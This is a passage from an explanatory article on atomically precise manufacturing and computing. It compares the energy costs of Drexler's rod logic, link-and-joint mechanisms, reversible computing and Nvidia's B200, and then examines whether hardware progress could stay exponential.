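Another plan is to use light to expose the larger areas of a device and a tip to write the few parts that need atomic precision. Experiments at a Swiss synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense beams of light, have shown that extreme ultraviolet light can strip hydrogen from silicon. But the process takes up to 18,000 joules per square centimetre, about 600,000 times the typical dose for printing a chip. Kazazis and colleagues, who wrote this part of the roadmap, estimate that with more powerful future light sources, an exposure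 would take several minutes per chip. They think this could be acceptable for quantum computers, which need far fewer parts than ordinary processors.

A slow tip could also be useful for making a master pattern. Zyvex Labs has shown that hydrogen removal, followed by deposition and etching, can make a stamp with lines as narrow as 6 nanometres. A factory could press many copies from one stamp. The copies would lose the atomic precision of the original, so the method would help chip fabrication more than APM.

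Parallel tips would make quantum devices and stamps practical long before they made bulk products. An array of a million tips, each handling 1,000 atoms a second with full precision, would need about 1.6 billion years to place the atoms in a kilogram of carbon. Randall therefore expects today's large instruments to make atomically precise parts for microscopic machines, which would make parts for smaller and faster machines, until there were enough of them to make products in bulk. The first step would be a small solid component, such as a cube 10 nanometres on a side, which Randall says mechanosynthesis could finish relatively quickly. A diamond cube of that size would contain about 176,000 atoms, nearly 10,000 times as many as the carbon X.

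## How much could atomically precise parts improve computers?

Atomically precise parts could, in theory, make computers far more energy-efficient. Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems* that a computer made of sliding diamond rods could carry out 10^16 instructions a second per watt. An AI chip on sale in 2026 performs about 4.5 × 10^12 simple arithmetic operations a second per watt, about 2,000 times fewer, although an instruction and an arithmetic operation aren't the same thing. Nobody has built a computer like Drexler's, and its efficiency depends heavily on how much energy the rods would lose as they move, which is in dispute.

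APM could also improve computers in a less exotic way, by making electronic chips with every atom in its intended place. People often conflate this proposal with the one for mechanical computers, but the famous numbers are all for the mechanical designs.

### Transistors without the randomness

An atomically precise chip would have no ragged edges or randomly scattered dopants, so designers could drop some of the margins they now leave for slow transistors. The gain would probably be modest. Intel's 18A-P process, which varies less than 18A, performs only 9% better, and other changes may account for part of that.

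Lowering the voltage could save more energy, because the energy needed to charge a circuit rises with the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. Designers can't go very low today, partly because threshold voltages vary from one transistor to the next. Heat also limits how low they can go. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, cutting the gate voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the current by at most a factor of ten, so a transistor running on a very small voltage hardly switches off. Perfect placement of atoms wouldn't change this. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, cite an estimate that a standard transistor needs at least 100 kT to switch, or about 4 × 10^-19 joules.

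A nanofactory wouldn't have to make ordinary transistors, though. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic* (Lent, Liu and Lu, 2006) analyses circuits in which each cell is a single molecule. The position of electric charge within the molecule represents a 0 or a 1, and neighbouring molecules affect each other through electrical forces, so no current has to flow between cells. Such a circuit would need a huge number of molecules in exact positions, which APM is supposed to make possible.

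Electronic devices would probably also be faster than mechanical ones, because electrons are thousands of times lighter than atoms. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the limit for mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and suggests that electronic devices could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Mechanical designs are attractive mainly because they're easier to analyse, so rod logic is best read as an attempt to show the minimum that APM could achieve. The calculations have to be right for that minimum to hold, but if they are, something better may well be possible.

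### How rod logic computes

In rod logic, a rod about 1 nanometre wide slides between two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. Other rods cross it at right angles, and all of them have small knobs. If a knob on one rod blocks a knob on another, the second rod can't move.

An output rod that crosses two input rods can work as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. An input rod set to 0 leaves a knob in the output rod's path, and an input rod set to 1 moves the knob clear. The machine then pulls on the output rod through a spring. If both inputs are 1, the output rod slides, which counts as an output of 0. If either input is 0, the output rod stays put and the spring stretches, which counts as an output of 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone.

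The crossing also works as an amplifier. A small force can move an input rod while nothing is pushing against it, and the rod can then block a much larger force. Without amplification, signals would fade as they passed from gate to gate.

Drexler arranges the rods in grids. In one common arrangement, a clock mechanism pulls three sets of rods in turn to compute a group of logical functions. A flywheel stores energy between pulls, and registers hold the results for the next cycle.

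### Do Drexler's figures fit together?

Open Philanthropy reproduces the main computing figures from *Nanosystems*. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second.

| Property | Drexler's figure | In other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of a logic gate | About 10^-26 m³ | A cube about 2 nm on a side |
| Switching time | About 0.1 ns | Ten switches in one cycle of a 1 GHz clock |
| Energy lost per switch | Under 10^-21 J | About a quarter of kT at room temperature |
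| Efficiency | 10^16 instructions per second per watt | 10^-16 J per instruction |
| Compact parallel computer | 10^15 MIPS | 10^21 instructions per second |
| Cooling | About 10^5 W from a cubic centimetre | 100 one-kilowatt heaters |

The last three rows agree exactly. A computer running 10^21 instructions a second at 10^16 per watt draws 10^5 watts, which is the most heat Drexler thinks a cubic centimetre can shed. To remove that much heat, his design uses coolant flowing through finely branching pipes at close to the speed of sound.

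*Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes Drexler's benchmark processor, which allows a more detailed check. The processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers, fits in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, runs about a billion instructions a second and uses about 60 nanowatts. That is 6 × 10^-17 joules per instruction, slightly better than the headline figure. At about 16 cubic nanometres each, the gates take up a quarter of the cube, which leaves room for the flywheel and the drive machinery.

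However, the processors give off too much heat to be packed tightly. Each one dissipates 60 nanowatts in 6.4 × 10^-20 cubic metres, a power density of about 10^12 watts per cubic metre. A solid cubic centimetre of them would give off almost a million watts, about ten times what the cooling system can remove. At full speed, they could therefore fill only about a tenth of the volume, so heat limits how much computing fits into a small space more than gate size does. That tenth would hold 1.7 trillion processors and run 1.7 × 10^21 instructions a second, which is still consistent with the figure of 10^15 MIPS.

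A rod-logic gate of 16 cubic nanometres would have a footprint more than 500 times smaller than that of a transistor in Intel's 18A memory. Designers could also stack the gates in three dimensions, but gates packed that densely could run at full speed only if each gave off almost no heat.

### Why erasing a bit makes heat

Drexler's registers show why some heat is unavoidable. Each register stores a bit as the position of a small ball in a closed channel. A barrier across the middle keeps the ball on the left for 0 or on the right for 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier so the ball can move through the whole channel. A rod then pushes in from the right until the ball is confined to the left half, and the machine raises the barrier again, leaving the register at 0 whatever it held before.

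The ball resists the rod because heat keeps it bouncing around, like a gas with a single molecule. When the ball has a length x to move in, it pushes on the rod with an average force of kT/x. Squeezing it from the full length L down to L/2 therefore takes the work

∫ (kT/x) dx, from L/2 to L = kT ln 2

The ball is no hotter afterwards than before, so all of this work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 K, that heat is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. This is the Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, and experiments have confirmed it.

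Frank's *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* explains the limit in terms of information, so the limit doesn't depend on balls and rods. The laws of physics never let two different states merge into one. If a register is set to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, the difference between those starting values must still exist somewhere. It goes into the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat.

Drexler's switching energy of under 10^-21 joules is about a third of the Landauer limit. The benchmark processor's gates use 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than 1/200 of the limit. This is physically possible as long as moving a rod erases no information. When the output rod of a NAND gate slides, the input rods are still in position, so they preserve the inputs. The machine can pull back the output rod and then the input rods, which undoes the step and returns most of the energy to the springs and flywheel.

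The registers do erase information, and if all 10,000 of them reset in every cycle at the Landauer limit, they give off 29 nanowatts, about half of the processor's total. The million gates give off 13 nanowatts, so even frictionless gates would save only about a fifth of the power. To do much better than 10^16 instructions a second per watt, a designer would have to stop the registers from erasing as well.

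### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing extends the same trick to a whole program. Frank gives the example of a device B that stores the result of "A and C". An ordinary computer overwrites B when it needs the space, which erases a bit. But if A and C are still available, they determine the value in B, so a reversible computer can return B to a blank state by running the step backwards, which engineers call uncomputing.

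A reversible computer can therefore work out an answer, copy it into blank memory, and run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate bits. Suppose a program takes a million steps, each producing one bit, and gives a 64-bit answer. An ordinary computer at the Landauer limit would give off about 3 × 10^-15 joules as it discarded the intermediate bits. A reversible one would erase only the answer, giving off about 2 × 10^-19 joules.

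To achieve these savings, the program takes twice as many steps, and the machine has to store a million intermediate bits until it undoes them. Programmers can undo the work in stages, which needs less memory but repeats more steps.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly. Friction on a smoothly moving part is roughly proportional to its speed, so a step that takes ten times as long loses about a tenth of the energy. Ten slow machines could then do the work of one fast machine with a tenth of the energy, but someone would have to buy all ten. Reversible computing is therefore attractive when hardware is cheap and energy or cooling is expensive, as would be the case if APM worked as its supporters expect. Frank projected that by the middle of the century reversible computers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional ones for most high-performance work.

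Engineers have demonstrated reversible logic without molecular machinery, in superconducting circuits and in ordinary transistors. A conventional circuit loses the energy stored on its wires when it switches, but a reversible circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers most of that energy. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip made of ordinary transistors had recovered part of the energy in its circuits, using an electrical resonator on the same chip. The result was encouraging but small, because partial recovery doesn't gain much. A circuit that recycles half its energy is twice as efficient, while one that recycles 99% is a hundred times as efficient. Unlike mechanical rods, transistors also leak current whenever they are connected to a supply voltage, so slowing them beyond some point increases the losses.

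The equipment that drives the logic can also cancel out the energy savings. Whitelam (2026) points out in *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* that laboratory demonstrations of erasure near the Landauer limit have relied on measurement and feedback systems that use many orders of magnitude more energy than the operation itself. Whitelam addresses this problem in simulation, with a program that evolves logic operations and includes the control system's heat in the total. An estimate for Drexler's design would also have to include the heat from its flywheel and clock.

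### Rod logic against an accelerator

Nvidia's B200, on sale in 2026, is an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic in AI systems. Nvidia rates it at about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit floating-point operations a second at about 1,000 watts. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. At the rated speed, which real programs rarely reach, the B200 uses about 2.2 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Drexler's figure is 10^-16 joules per instruction, 2,200 times less.

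That ratio is easy to misuse because each instruction to a simple processor does only one small thing, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value. Without special circuits, multiplying two floating-point numbers can take dozens of instructions. If it took 50, rod logic's advantage would drop from 2,200 to about 45. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* overlooks this difference when it equates the benchmark processor's billion operations a second with about a gigaflop, which is a billion floating-point operations a second.

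The comparison is also unfair to rod logic because it sets a general-purpose rod processor against a specialised chip. Most of a general-purpose processor's gates do something other than arithmetic. An engineer with a nanofactory could build an accelerator out of rods instead. As a rough guess, an 8-bit multiplication followed by an addition might take 1,000 gates and erase 30 bits. At Drexler's figure for gates and the Landauer limit for erasure, this comes to 10^-19 joules for the two operations, or about four million times less per operation than the B200. Nearly all of that energy would go to erasure. But the B200's figure includes moving data around the chip, which the rod estimate leaves out, so four million is too high for a complete machine.

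Better electronics could deliver part of this gain. If an 8-bit operation involved 2,000 transistor switches at the estimated minimum of 100 kT each, it would take about 8 × 10^-16 joules, nearly 300 times less than the B200 uses. Large improvements on today's chips therefore don't require mechanical computers, although wires could keep the energy use of real circuits well above that minimum.

### Memory and distance

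Arithmetic uses only part of a computer's energy. The B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory chips. At a typical 4 picojoules per bit, this takes about 250 watts, a quarter of the accelerator's total power. If APM eliminated all the accelerator's energy use except for these memory reads, the machine would become four times as efficient, rather than thousands or millions of times.

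Some programs depend on memory even more. When a language model writes text for a single user, the accelerator reads each of the model's stored numbers about once per word and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit numbers, that is two operations per byte. The B200 can do more than 500 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time, and making them faster would not speed up the program. Companies avoid this by serving many users at once.

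Drexler's headline figures largely leave out memory. At one bit per register, the benchmark processor's 10,000 registers hold 1.25 kilobytes. Any data beyond that has to come from outside the processor, and the 60 nanowatts don't include the energy for fetching it.

Atomically precise memory could be extremely dense, though. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that blocks of register rods could store about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre. At that density, the B200's entire memory of about 190 gigabytes would fit into a cube just over 50 micrometres on a side, about the thickness of a hair. If half of the cubic-centimetre computer were memory of this kind, each of its 1.7 trillion processors would have almost 400 kilobytes nearby. Shorter distances between processors and memory would save time and energy, which could help many programs more than better gates would.

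Distance remains a problem for a purely mechanical machine, because a push travels along a diamond rod at about the speed of sound in diamond, roughly 10,000 metres a second. It crosses the benchmark processor in 40 picoseconds but takes a microsecond to cross a centimetre, which is 1,000 cycles for a processor running at 1 gigahertz. Electrical signals can travel about 10,000 times faster, so a large machine would probably use wires or light for its long connections even if its gates were mechanical. Such a machine would suit tasks that split into many nearly independent pieces, but it might deliver far less than 10^15 MIPS on other tasks.

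### Noise, friction and larger rods

Every figure for rod logic is based on the assumption that a rod loses very little energy as it slides. Some critics think the real losses would be at least a thousand times higher. Their argument uses the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a general result in physics. According to the theorem, whatever drains energy from a moving part must also shake it at random, so more friction means more jitter. This happens because a part that can pass energy to the atoms around it can also receive energy from them.

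The critics estimate that the energy losses Drexler predicts are about as low as flawless, solid diamond would allow at these speeds. Separate rods that slide against and bump into one another should lose much more. The critics also calculate that the random forces implied by Drexler's friction figures are within a small factor of the quantum-mechanical minimum for a mechanism that controls position so tightly and quickly. Room-temperature machinery normally operates far above that minimum, so they take this as a sign that the friction figures are unrealistically low.

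Defenders reply that a rod has to be in the right place only at the end of its travel, where a knob meets a stop. That contact is nearly as stiff as a chemical bond, so heat is very unlikely to push the rod the 0.7 nanometres needed to cause a wrong answer. This reply is convincing about errors, and the critics accept that the design as described would hold its rods in place, but the reply doesn't address the point about lost energy.

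Errors are also the easier problem to fix by changing the design. Merkle (1991) explained in *Reliability of nanocomputers* that Drexler's error rate of one in 10^12 was a design target, not a limit. At that rate, a million gates switching a billion times a second would make about 1,000 errors a second, which is too many for a whole computer. But parts twice as big are twice as stiff, and because the error rate falls exponentially with stiffness, Merkle expected it to drop below one in 10^24. Cooling the machine with liquid nitrogen would reduce it to less than one in 10^40. Shorter rods with fewer inputs would also help.

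All of these changes have drawbacks. Doubling every dimension gives a gate eight times the volume and makes each rod eight times as heavy. If the clock rate stays the same, each rod also moves twice as fast, so it carries 32 times as much kinetic energy, all of which the machine has to recover at the end of the stroke. The critics accept that larger and slower rods would work eventually, but doubt that they would compete with transistors.

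A thousandfold increase in friction would matter more for a general-purpose mechanical computer than for a specialised one. The benchmark processor would then use 1.3 × 10^-14 joules per instruction, only 17 times less than the B200 uses for an 8-bit operation. An instruction usually achieves less than one of those operations, so the processor's advantage could disappear. The rod-logic accelerator would still use about 30,000 times less energy for its arithmetic than the B200, because it has so few gates per operation. Whether a general-purpose mechanical computer is worth building could therefore depend on how the friction dispute is resolved, while a specialised one could tolerate much larger errors in the friction estimates.

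Computer models haven't resolved the dispute. *rod logic*, a set of technical notes on atom-by-atom designs, describes a simulation in which rods switched in 23 picoseconds, faster than Drexler's 0.1 nanoseconds (100 picoseconds). But the simulation artificially damped the rods' motion to keep the calculation stable, and stronger damping raised the minimum switching time to about 46 picoseconds. Because the damping was an input to the simulation, the results can't show how much friction a real rod would have.

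### Links and joints instead of sliding rods

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer that avoids sliding friction by using only stiff bars and the pivots that connect them. In a molecular version, the bars could be carbon nanotubes, and each pivot could be a pair of single chemical bonds around which a part turns.

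The basic unit is a "lock". It has an upper and a lower frame, each shaped like a parallelogram that can lean to one side, and a link that connects the two. At first, all the uprights are parallel and either frame can lean. When one leans, it tilts the link, which leaves the other frame with a bar at the wrong angle and jams it, so the two frames can never lean at the same time.

A second unit, the "balance", is a bar with a lock at each end. A clock pushes the bar in the middle. If the lock at one end has jammed, only the other end can move, so the data determine which end moves. Locks and balances are enough to build every logic gate and memory. Running the clock backwards reverses the computation, which makes the design suitable for reversible computing.

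Merkle and colleagues calculate that one joint would lose about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per operation at 100 megahertz. A complete lock would lose about ten times as much, which is 100,000 times below the Landauer limit. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) puts the loss for a joint at about 70,000 times below the limit, but Merkle and colleagues' figure implies more than a million. The 70,000 figure is closer to their result for a whole lock.

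The design gives up compactness in return. A model of just part of one gate has 120,695 atoms and occupies about 6,000 cubic nanometres, about 600 times the volume of Drexler's gate. The design's clock rate is 100 megahertz, a tenth of the benchmark processor's.

*Back to the Future* (2018) reports an estimate of 1.28 × 10^21 floating-point operations a second per watt for a complete computer of this type. That is about 280 million times the B200's rating, though the two figures may refer to different number formats. Each operation would use 7.8 × 10^-22 joules, so the computer could erase only about one bit for every four operations. A program that discarded an 8-bit result with every operation would use about 30 times as much energy. The estimate therefore applies to software that is almost entirely reversible, which hardly anyone writes today.

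The friction figures come from computer simulation. *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) reports that the joints lose so little energy that a direct simulation would have to run for a very long time to show the loss. The researchers instead inferred the friction from the joint's random jiggling, using the same fluctuation–dissipation theorem that critics use against rod logic. They simulated an isolated joint, and the attached bars and neighbouring joints in a working gate could change the result.

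Mechanical gates also lose energy when they stop, not just through friction at the joints. Seet and colleagues point out that each stop wastes any energy of motion the machine fails to recover. In an example by Merkle and colleagues, the moving half of a lock reaches 6.3 metres a second, which gives it about 1.8 × 10^-20 joules. To keep this loss as small as the friction in the joints, the machine would have to recover all but about one part in 700,000. Seet and colleagues cite vibrating microscope probes in ultra-high vacuum that lose between one part in 1,000 and one part in 10,000 for each radian, about a sixth of a cycle. At the lowest of these rates, the lock would still lose about 75 times as much energy as the joints do. Seet and colleagues expect logic gates to perform worse than the probes, because gates are less rigid and less elastic. The published friction figure therefore covers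 only part of the energy lost. But a loss of one part in 10,000 would still be less than a thousandth of the Landauer limit, so the concept could survive a large correction.

Seet and colleagues propose much smaller gates, driven by external rotating fields, whose parts carry barely more energy than heat alone gives them. In simulations with thermal noise, single components ran close to the thermodynamic limit, and a small adding circuit worked. But errors became too common when the gates were chained directly, so the circuit needed several external controls and signal boosters to suppress them. Good individual gates therefore don't guarantee a working computer. Chemists also can't yet make these gates efficiently.

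Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2020) describe the link-and-joint design in *Mechanical computing systems*, a US patent now owned by CBN Nano Technologies, the company behind the carbon-placing experiments. The design also works at larger sizes, but has no energy advantage there. Merkle and colleagues estimate that ordinary micromachining could fit the equivalent of about 2,200 transistors onto a silicon square 2.8 centimetres on a side, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971.

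Experiments on mechanical logic near the molecular scale are very limited. In 1996 researchers made a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size, similar to one of Drexler's gates, and operated it with the tip of an atomic force microscope. No experiment has measured the energy figures for rod logic or for molecular joints.

| Quantity | Energy (J) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit operation on the B200 | 2.2 × 10^-13 | Manufacturer's ratings for a working product |
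| One instruction in rod logic | About 10^-16 | Drexler's calculation |
| One switch of a standard transistor, at best | 4 × 10^-19 | Theoretical estimate |
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | Theory, confirmed by experiment |
| One floating-point operation with links and joints | 7.8 × 10^-22 | Estimate for a complete computer |
| One rod-logic gate, per cycle | 1.3 × 10^-23 | Drexler's calculation |
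| One lock at 100 MHz, joint friction only | About 2 × 10^-26 | Simulation of a single joint, scaled up |

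## Would hardware progress stay exponential?

Atomically precise manufacturing could produce one large improvement in computers, but that alone wouldn't keep them improving exponentially. For that, they would have to improve by the same proportion every couple of years. The parts in the molecular designs described above are already close to the smallest possible size, so shrinking them further could provide few of the later improvements.

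### The argument from earlier technologies

The philosopher Bostrom (1998) pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law had already survived several changes of technology, from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and finally chips with very large numbers of transistors. He saw no reason why flat silicon chips should be the last step. Molecular nanotechnology appears only in a footnote, as something to consider "in the longer term", along with "maybe quantum computing". A 2005 postscript mentions it again, but as a way to copy a human brain into a computer rather than to build chips.

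Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. After that, he wrote, forecasters would have to consider what is physically feasible, and they can't infer from feasibility when anyone will build it. He added that the industry was spending $20 to $30 billion a year on chip research, and that progress could slow once this spending levelled off.

The inventor Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, was far more confident. He plotted the inflation-adjusted computing speed that $1,000 bought for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Before 1950 this speed doubled every three years, and by 2001 it was doubling about every year. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on his chart. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as a new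 one takes over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. The Kurzweil Library's *Internet Insight* (2002) quotes him calling this sixth technology "three-dimensional molecular computing". That overlaps with APM, but his main example was circuits made of carbon nanotubes, which don't require a nanofactory.

Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

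V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

The model's solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises. But the model has no term for a physical limit, and it assumes that each new piece of knowledge helps as much as the last. If V rose only with the logarithm of W, progress would slow. The exponential therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and evidence for it has to come from the history of hardware.

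That history contains only four changes of technology, and in each case the successor was already working when computers needed it. Telephone exchanges used relays, and radios used vacuum tubes, before computers did. By contrast, APM has so far produced an X made of 18 carbon atoms. The history also supports the claim that something will follow silicon chips, but it gives no particular reason to expect APM rather than another of the candidates Kurzweil listed, such as optical, DNA or quantum computing.

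### How the forecasts turned out

Bostrom expected "present silicon technology" to reach its physical limit in about 2007. Chipmakers did run into serious trouble around then. Operating voltages had been falling as transistors shrank, which kept heat under control, but they have not since dropped below about 0.7 volts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. Clock speeds stalled too. In the early 2000s Frank wrote of the 3 gigahertz "that we enjoy today", and Nvidia's H100 accelerator, launched in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

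Transistor counts still kept doubling. Chipmakers changed the transistor's materials and then its shape, and Intel's finest lines are now about 16 nanometres wide, whereas Bostrom had hoped that improved masks would allow 130. He was roughly right if "present silicon technology" means the flat transistor of 1998, but wrong by decades if it means silicon in general. Chipmakers adopted several of the methods he listed for getting past the limit, including extreme ultraviolet light, more layers and 300-millimetre wafers, but molecular nanotechnology contributed nothing.

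Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. He was counting simple calculations of the kind used in neural networks, so 8-bit arithmetic is a reasonable match. By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. An 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations, so $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations a second. That is 1/114 of Kurzweil's figure, nearly three years after his date. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the data, reached 1/44 of it. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of the gap.

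At the current pace, it would take until about 2037 for $1,000 to buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain. He expected it to cost one cent by then. Progress has been exponential, as he predicted, but the growth rate has not accelerated as he expected.

### How many doublings is a better device worth?

Making a device G times better than today's takes log₂ G doublings. A millionfold gain therefore takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years at two years each. The table applies this conversion to the previous section's energy-efficiency estimates, all measured against Nvidia's B200 accelerator.

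| Gain over the B200 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings | Years at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | General-purpose rod logic, at 50 instructions per operation | 5.5 | 11 |
| 2,200 | The same, counting an instruction as an operation | 11.1 | 22 |
| 1 million | Round number | 19.9 | 40 |
| 4 million | Rod-logic accelerator, arithmetic only | 21.9 | 44 |
| 280 million | Links and joints, almost fully reversible | 28.1 | 56 |

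Enormous disagreements look smaller when measured in doublings. If friction in molecular machinery were a thousand times worse than Drexler calculated, and the computer's efficiency fell in proportion, the loss would be about ten doublings, or 20 years of ordinary progress.

The last column gives the size of the gain but not its timing. Somebody might build a good molecular computer and raise efficiency a millionfold within a few years, after which it would level off. Or the first molecular computers might barely match silicon, and engineers might need 40 years to work through the 20 doublings. People living through the second case would notice nothing unusual, because the old trend would continue. After 40 years, efficiency would be the same in both cases.

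The gain also might not arrive even if the physics is sound. A new device usually has to beat the established one at something before anyone will pay to improve it. Gallium arsenide was on Bostrom's list of promising materials, and its transistors are faster than silicon ones. It found a market in radio chips but never displaced silicon in processors, because silicon was cheaper and kept getting better.

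Silicon's improvement also eats into the prize. Suppose a rod-logic computer would be 2,200 times as efficient as today's accelerators but takes 20 years to develop. If chips double in efficiency every two years in the meantime, they will be 1,024 times better by then, and the new machine's advantage will be about twofold. (Whether chips have that much room is another matter, which comes up below.)

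### What would drive the next doubling?

For decades chipmakers could repeat more or less the same step, making every part about 0.7 times as long and as wide, which halved its area. A rod-logic gate would take up about 1/500 of the area of a transistor in Intel's densest memory, which is about nine halvings. After that, this method stops working because atoms can't be made smaller.

According to Frank, ordinary materials can store at most a few bits per atom. Once devices get near that density, the only way to fit more storage into a machine of a given size is to add layers. Doubling the layers also doubles the heat that has to escape, unless each operation gives off less. Frank concludes that such a machine would need reversible computing to stay cool.

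Speed has a ceiling as well. Frank gives the highest rate at which conventional binary logic can switch at temperature T as

f = 2kT ln 2 / h

where h is Planck's constant. At room temperature this comes to about 8.7 terahertz, less than 3,000 times the 3-gigahertz chips he was writing about. That leaves between 11 and 12 doublings, and mechanical logic couldn't use any of them. Drexler's benchmark processor runs at about 1 gigahertz, so switching to it would be a step backwards in clock speed.

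Efficiency might keep rising for longer, because reversible machines lose less energy per step the slower they run. But doubling efficiency ten times this way would require about 1,000 times as much hardware. Even with a nanofactory, this can't go on forever, because the machines take up space and signals have to travel between them.

How hardware progresses after APM depends heavily on how crude the first products are. Crude products would leave engineers decades of refinement to do. If the first products were already close to Drexler's designs, most of that refinement would be done by the time they went on sale, and growth would have to come from making more of them.

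### More computers instead of better ones

The world's total computing capacity is the power supplied to computers multiplied by the operations they perform per joule. Doubling either one doubles the total, and a technology that makes factories could double the power supply repeatedly in a very short time. A nanofactory that copied itself in a day, as Phoenix imagines, would double the world's stock of machines daily as long as it had materials and energy.

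Energy would stop this growth first. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which is 2.2 million times as much, or 21 doublings. Daily doubling would reach that level in three weeks. Using all the sunlight would leave none for plants, and a limit of 1% would stop the growth more than six doublings earlier.

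Nuclear power wouldn't remove this limit, because all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Computers that released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C, not counting knock-on effects such as melting ice, and ten times as much heat would be catastrophic.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* does a similar calculation and gets a similar answer. It allows for a hundredfold rise in the share of the world's electricity that goes to AI chips, and a 3,000-fold rise in energy capture from solar power on Earth. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or 18 doublings. Solar power from the rest of the solar system would add another factor of a billion, or 30 doublings. Beyond that, as Bostrom observes, growth can't be exponential, because even a civilisation spreading outwards at the speed of light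 fills a volume that grows only with the cube of time.

These large numbers make quantity look more important than quality for the long-run total. But a million extra machines don't help a user who wants to run one program, unless the program can be split among them.

### What would become cheap?

Cheap fabrication is the main economic attraction of APM, but it matters less than it seems because fabrication is only part of a chip's price and a smaller share of a computer's total cost. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use the example of the H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Running it at 700 watts for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000. If a nanofactory made the same chip for nothing, the five-year cost would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, an elevenfold saving or about three and a half doublings.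 Further savings would have to come from cheaper electricity or from chips that use less of it.

Some of the $30,000 is also profit. Epoch AI prices Google's own chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is one reason they look like such good value compared with Nvidia's. A company that owned the only good designs for molecular computers could keep its prices high even if the computers cost very little to make.

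Design would stay expensive. Bostrom reported in 1998 that designing a new chip took about 400 engineers, and a nanofactory would need a design file just as a chip factory does. If anything, the file would be harder to write, because it would have to specify the position of every atom, which a chip design doesn't. Testing might get harder too. A cubic centimetre could hold over a trillion of Drexler's processors, and the computer would have to find and switch off the faulty ones by itself.

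The raw materials are mostly common elements and look cheap, as does the energy for manufacturing. Drexler's example factory gives off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat and takes an hour to make a kilogram of product, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the waste heat would represent about 11 cents of electricity per kilogram. The cost of purifying the feedstock is harder to guess because the design tolerates so few contaminants.

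A nanofactory might also make solar panels and bring down the price of electricity. That would ease the cost limit until land or sunlight ran short.

### How fast are conventional chips improving?

Computation per dollar is still growing quickly. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 36% to 66% a year, because the data cover just twelve quarters and most of the growth came from one new generation of Nvidia chips. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024.

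A comparison over a longer period supports the average, however. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or again about 1.7 years per doubling. The performance figures are peak ratings from specification sheets, and real programs run slower.

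Computation per joule is growing a little more slowly. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* finds that it doubles about every two years for the leading AI chips. Ho and colleagues cite work on computers more generally, which found that the doubling time lengthened from 1.5 years before 2000 to 2.7 years afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending must be growing by a factor of 1.68. More than half of the growth in computing power sold therefore comes from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the economy for long.

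### Stacking, packaging and new materials

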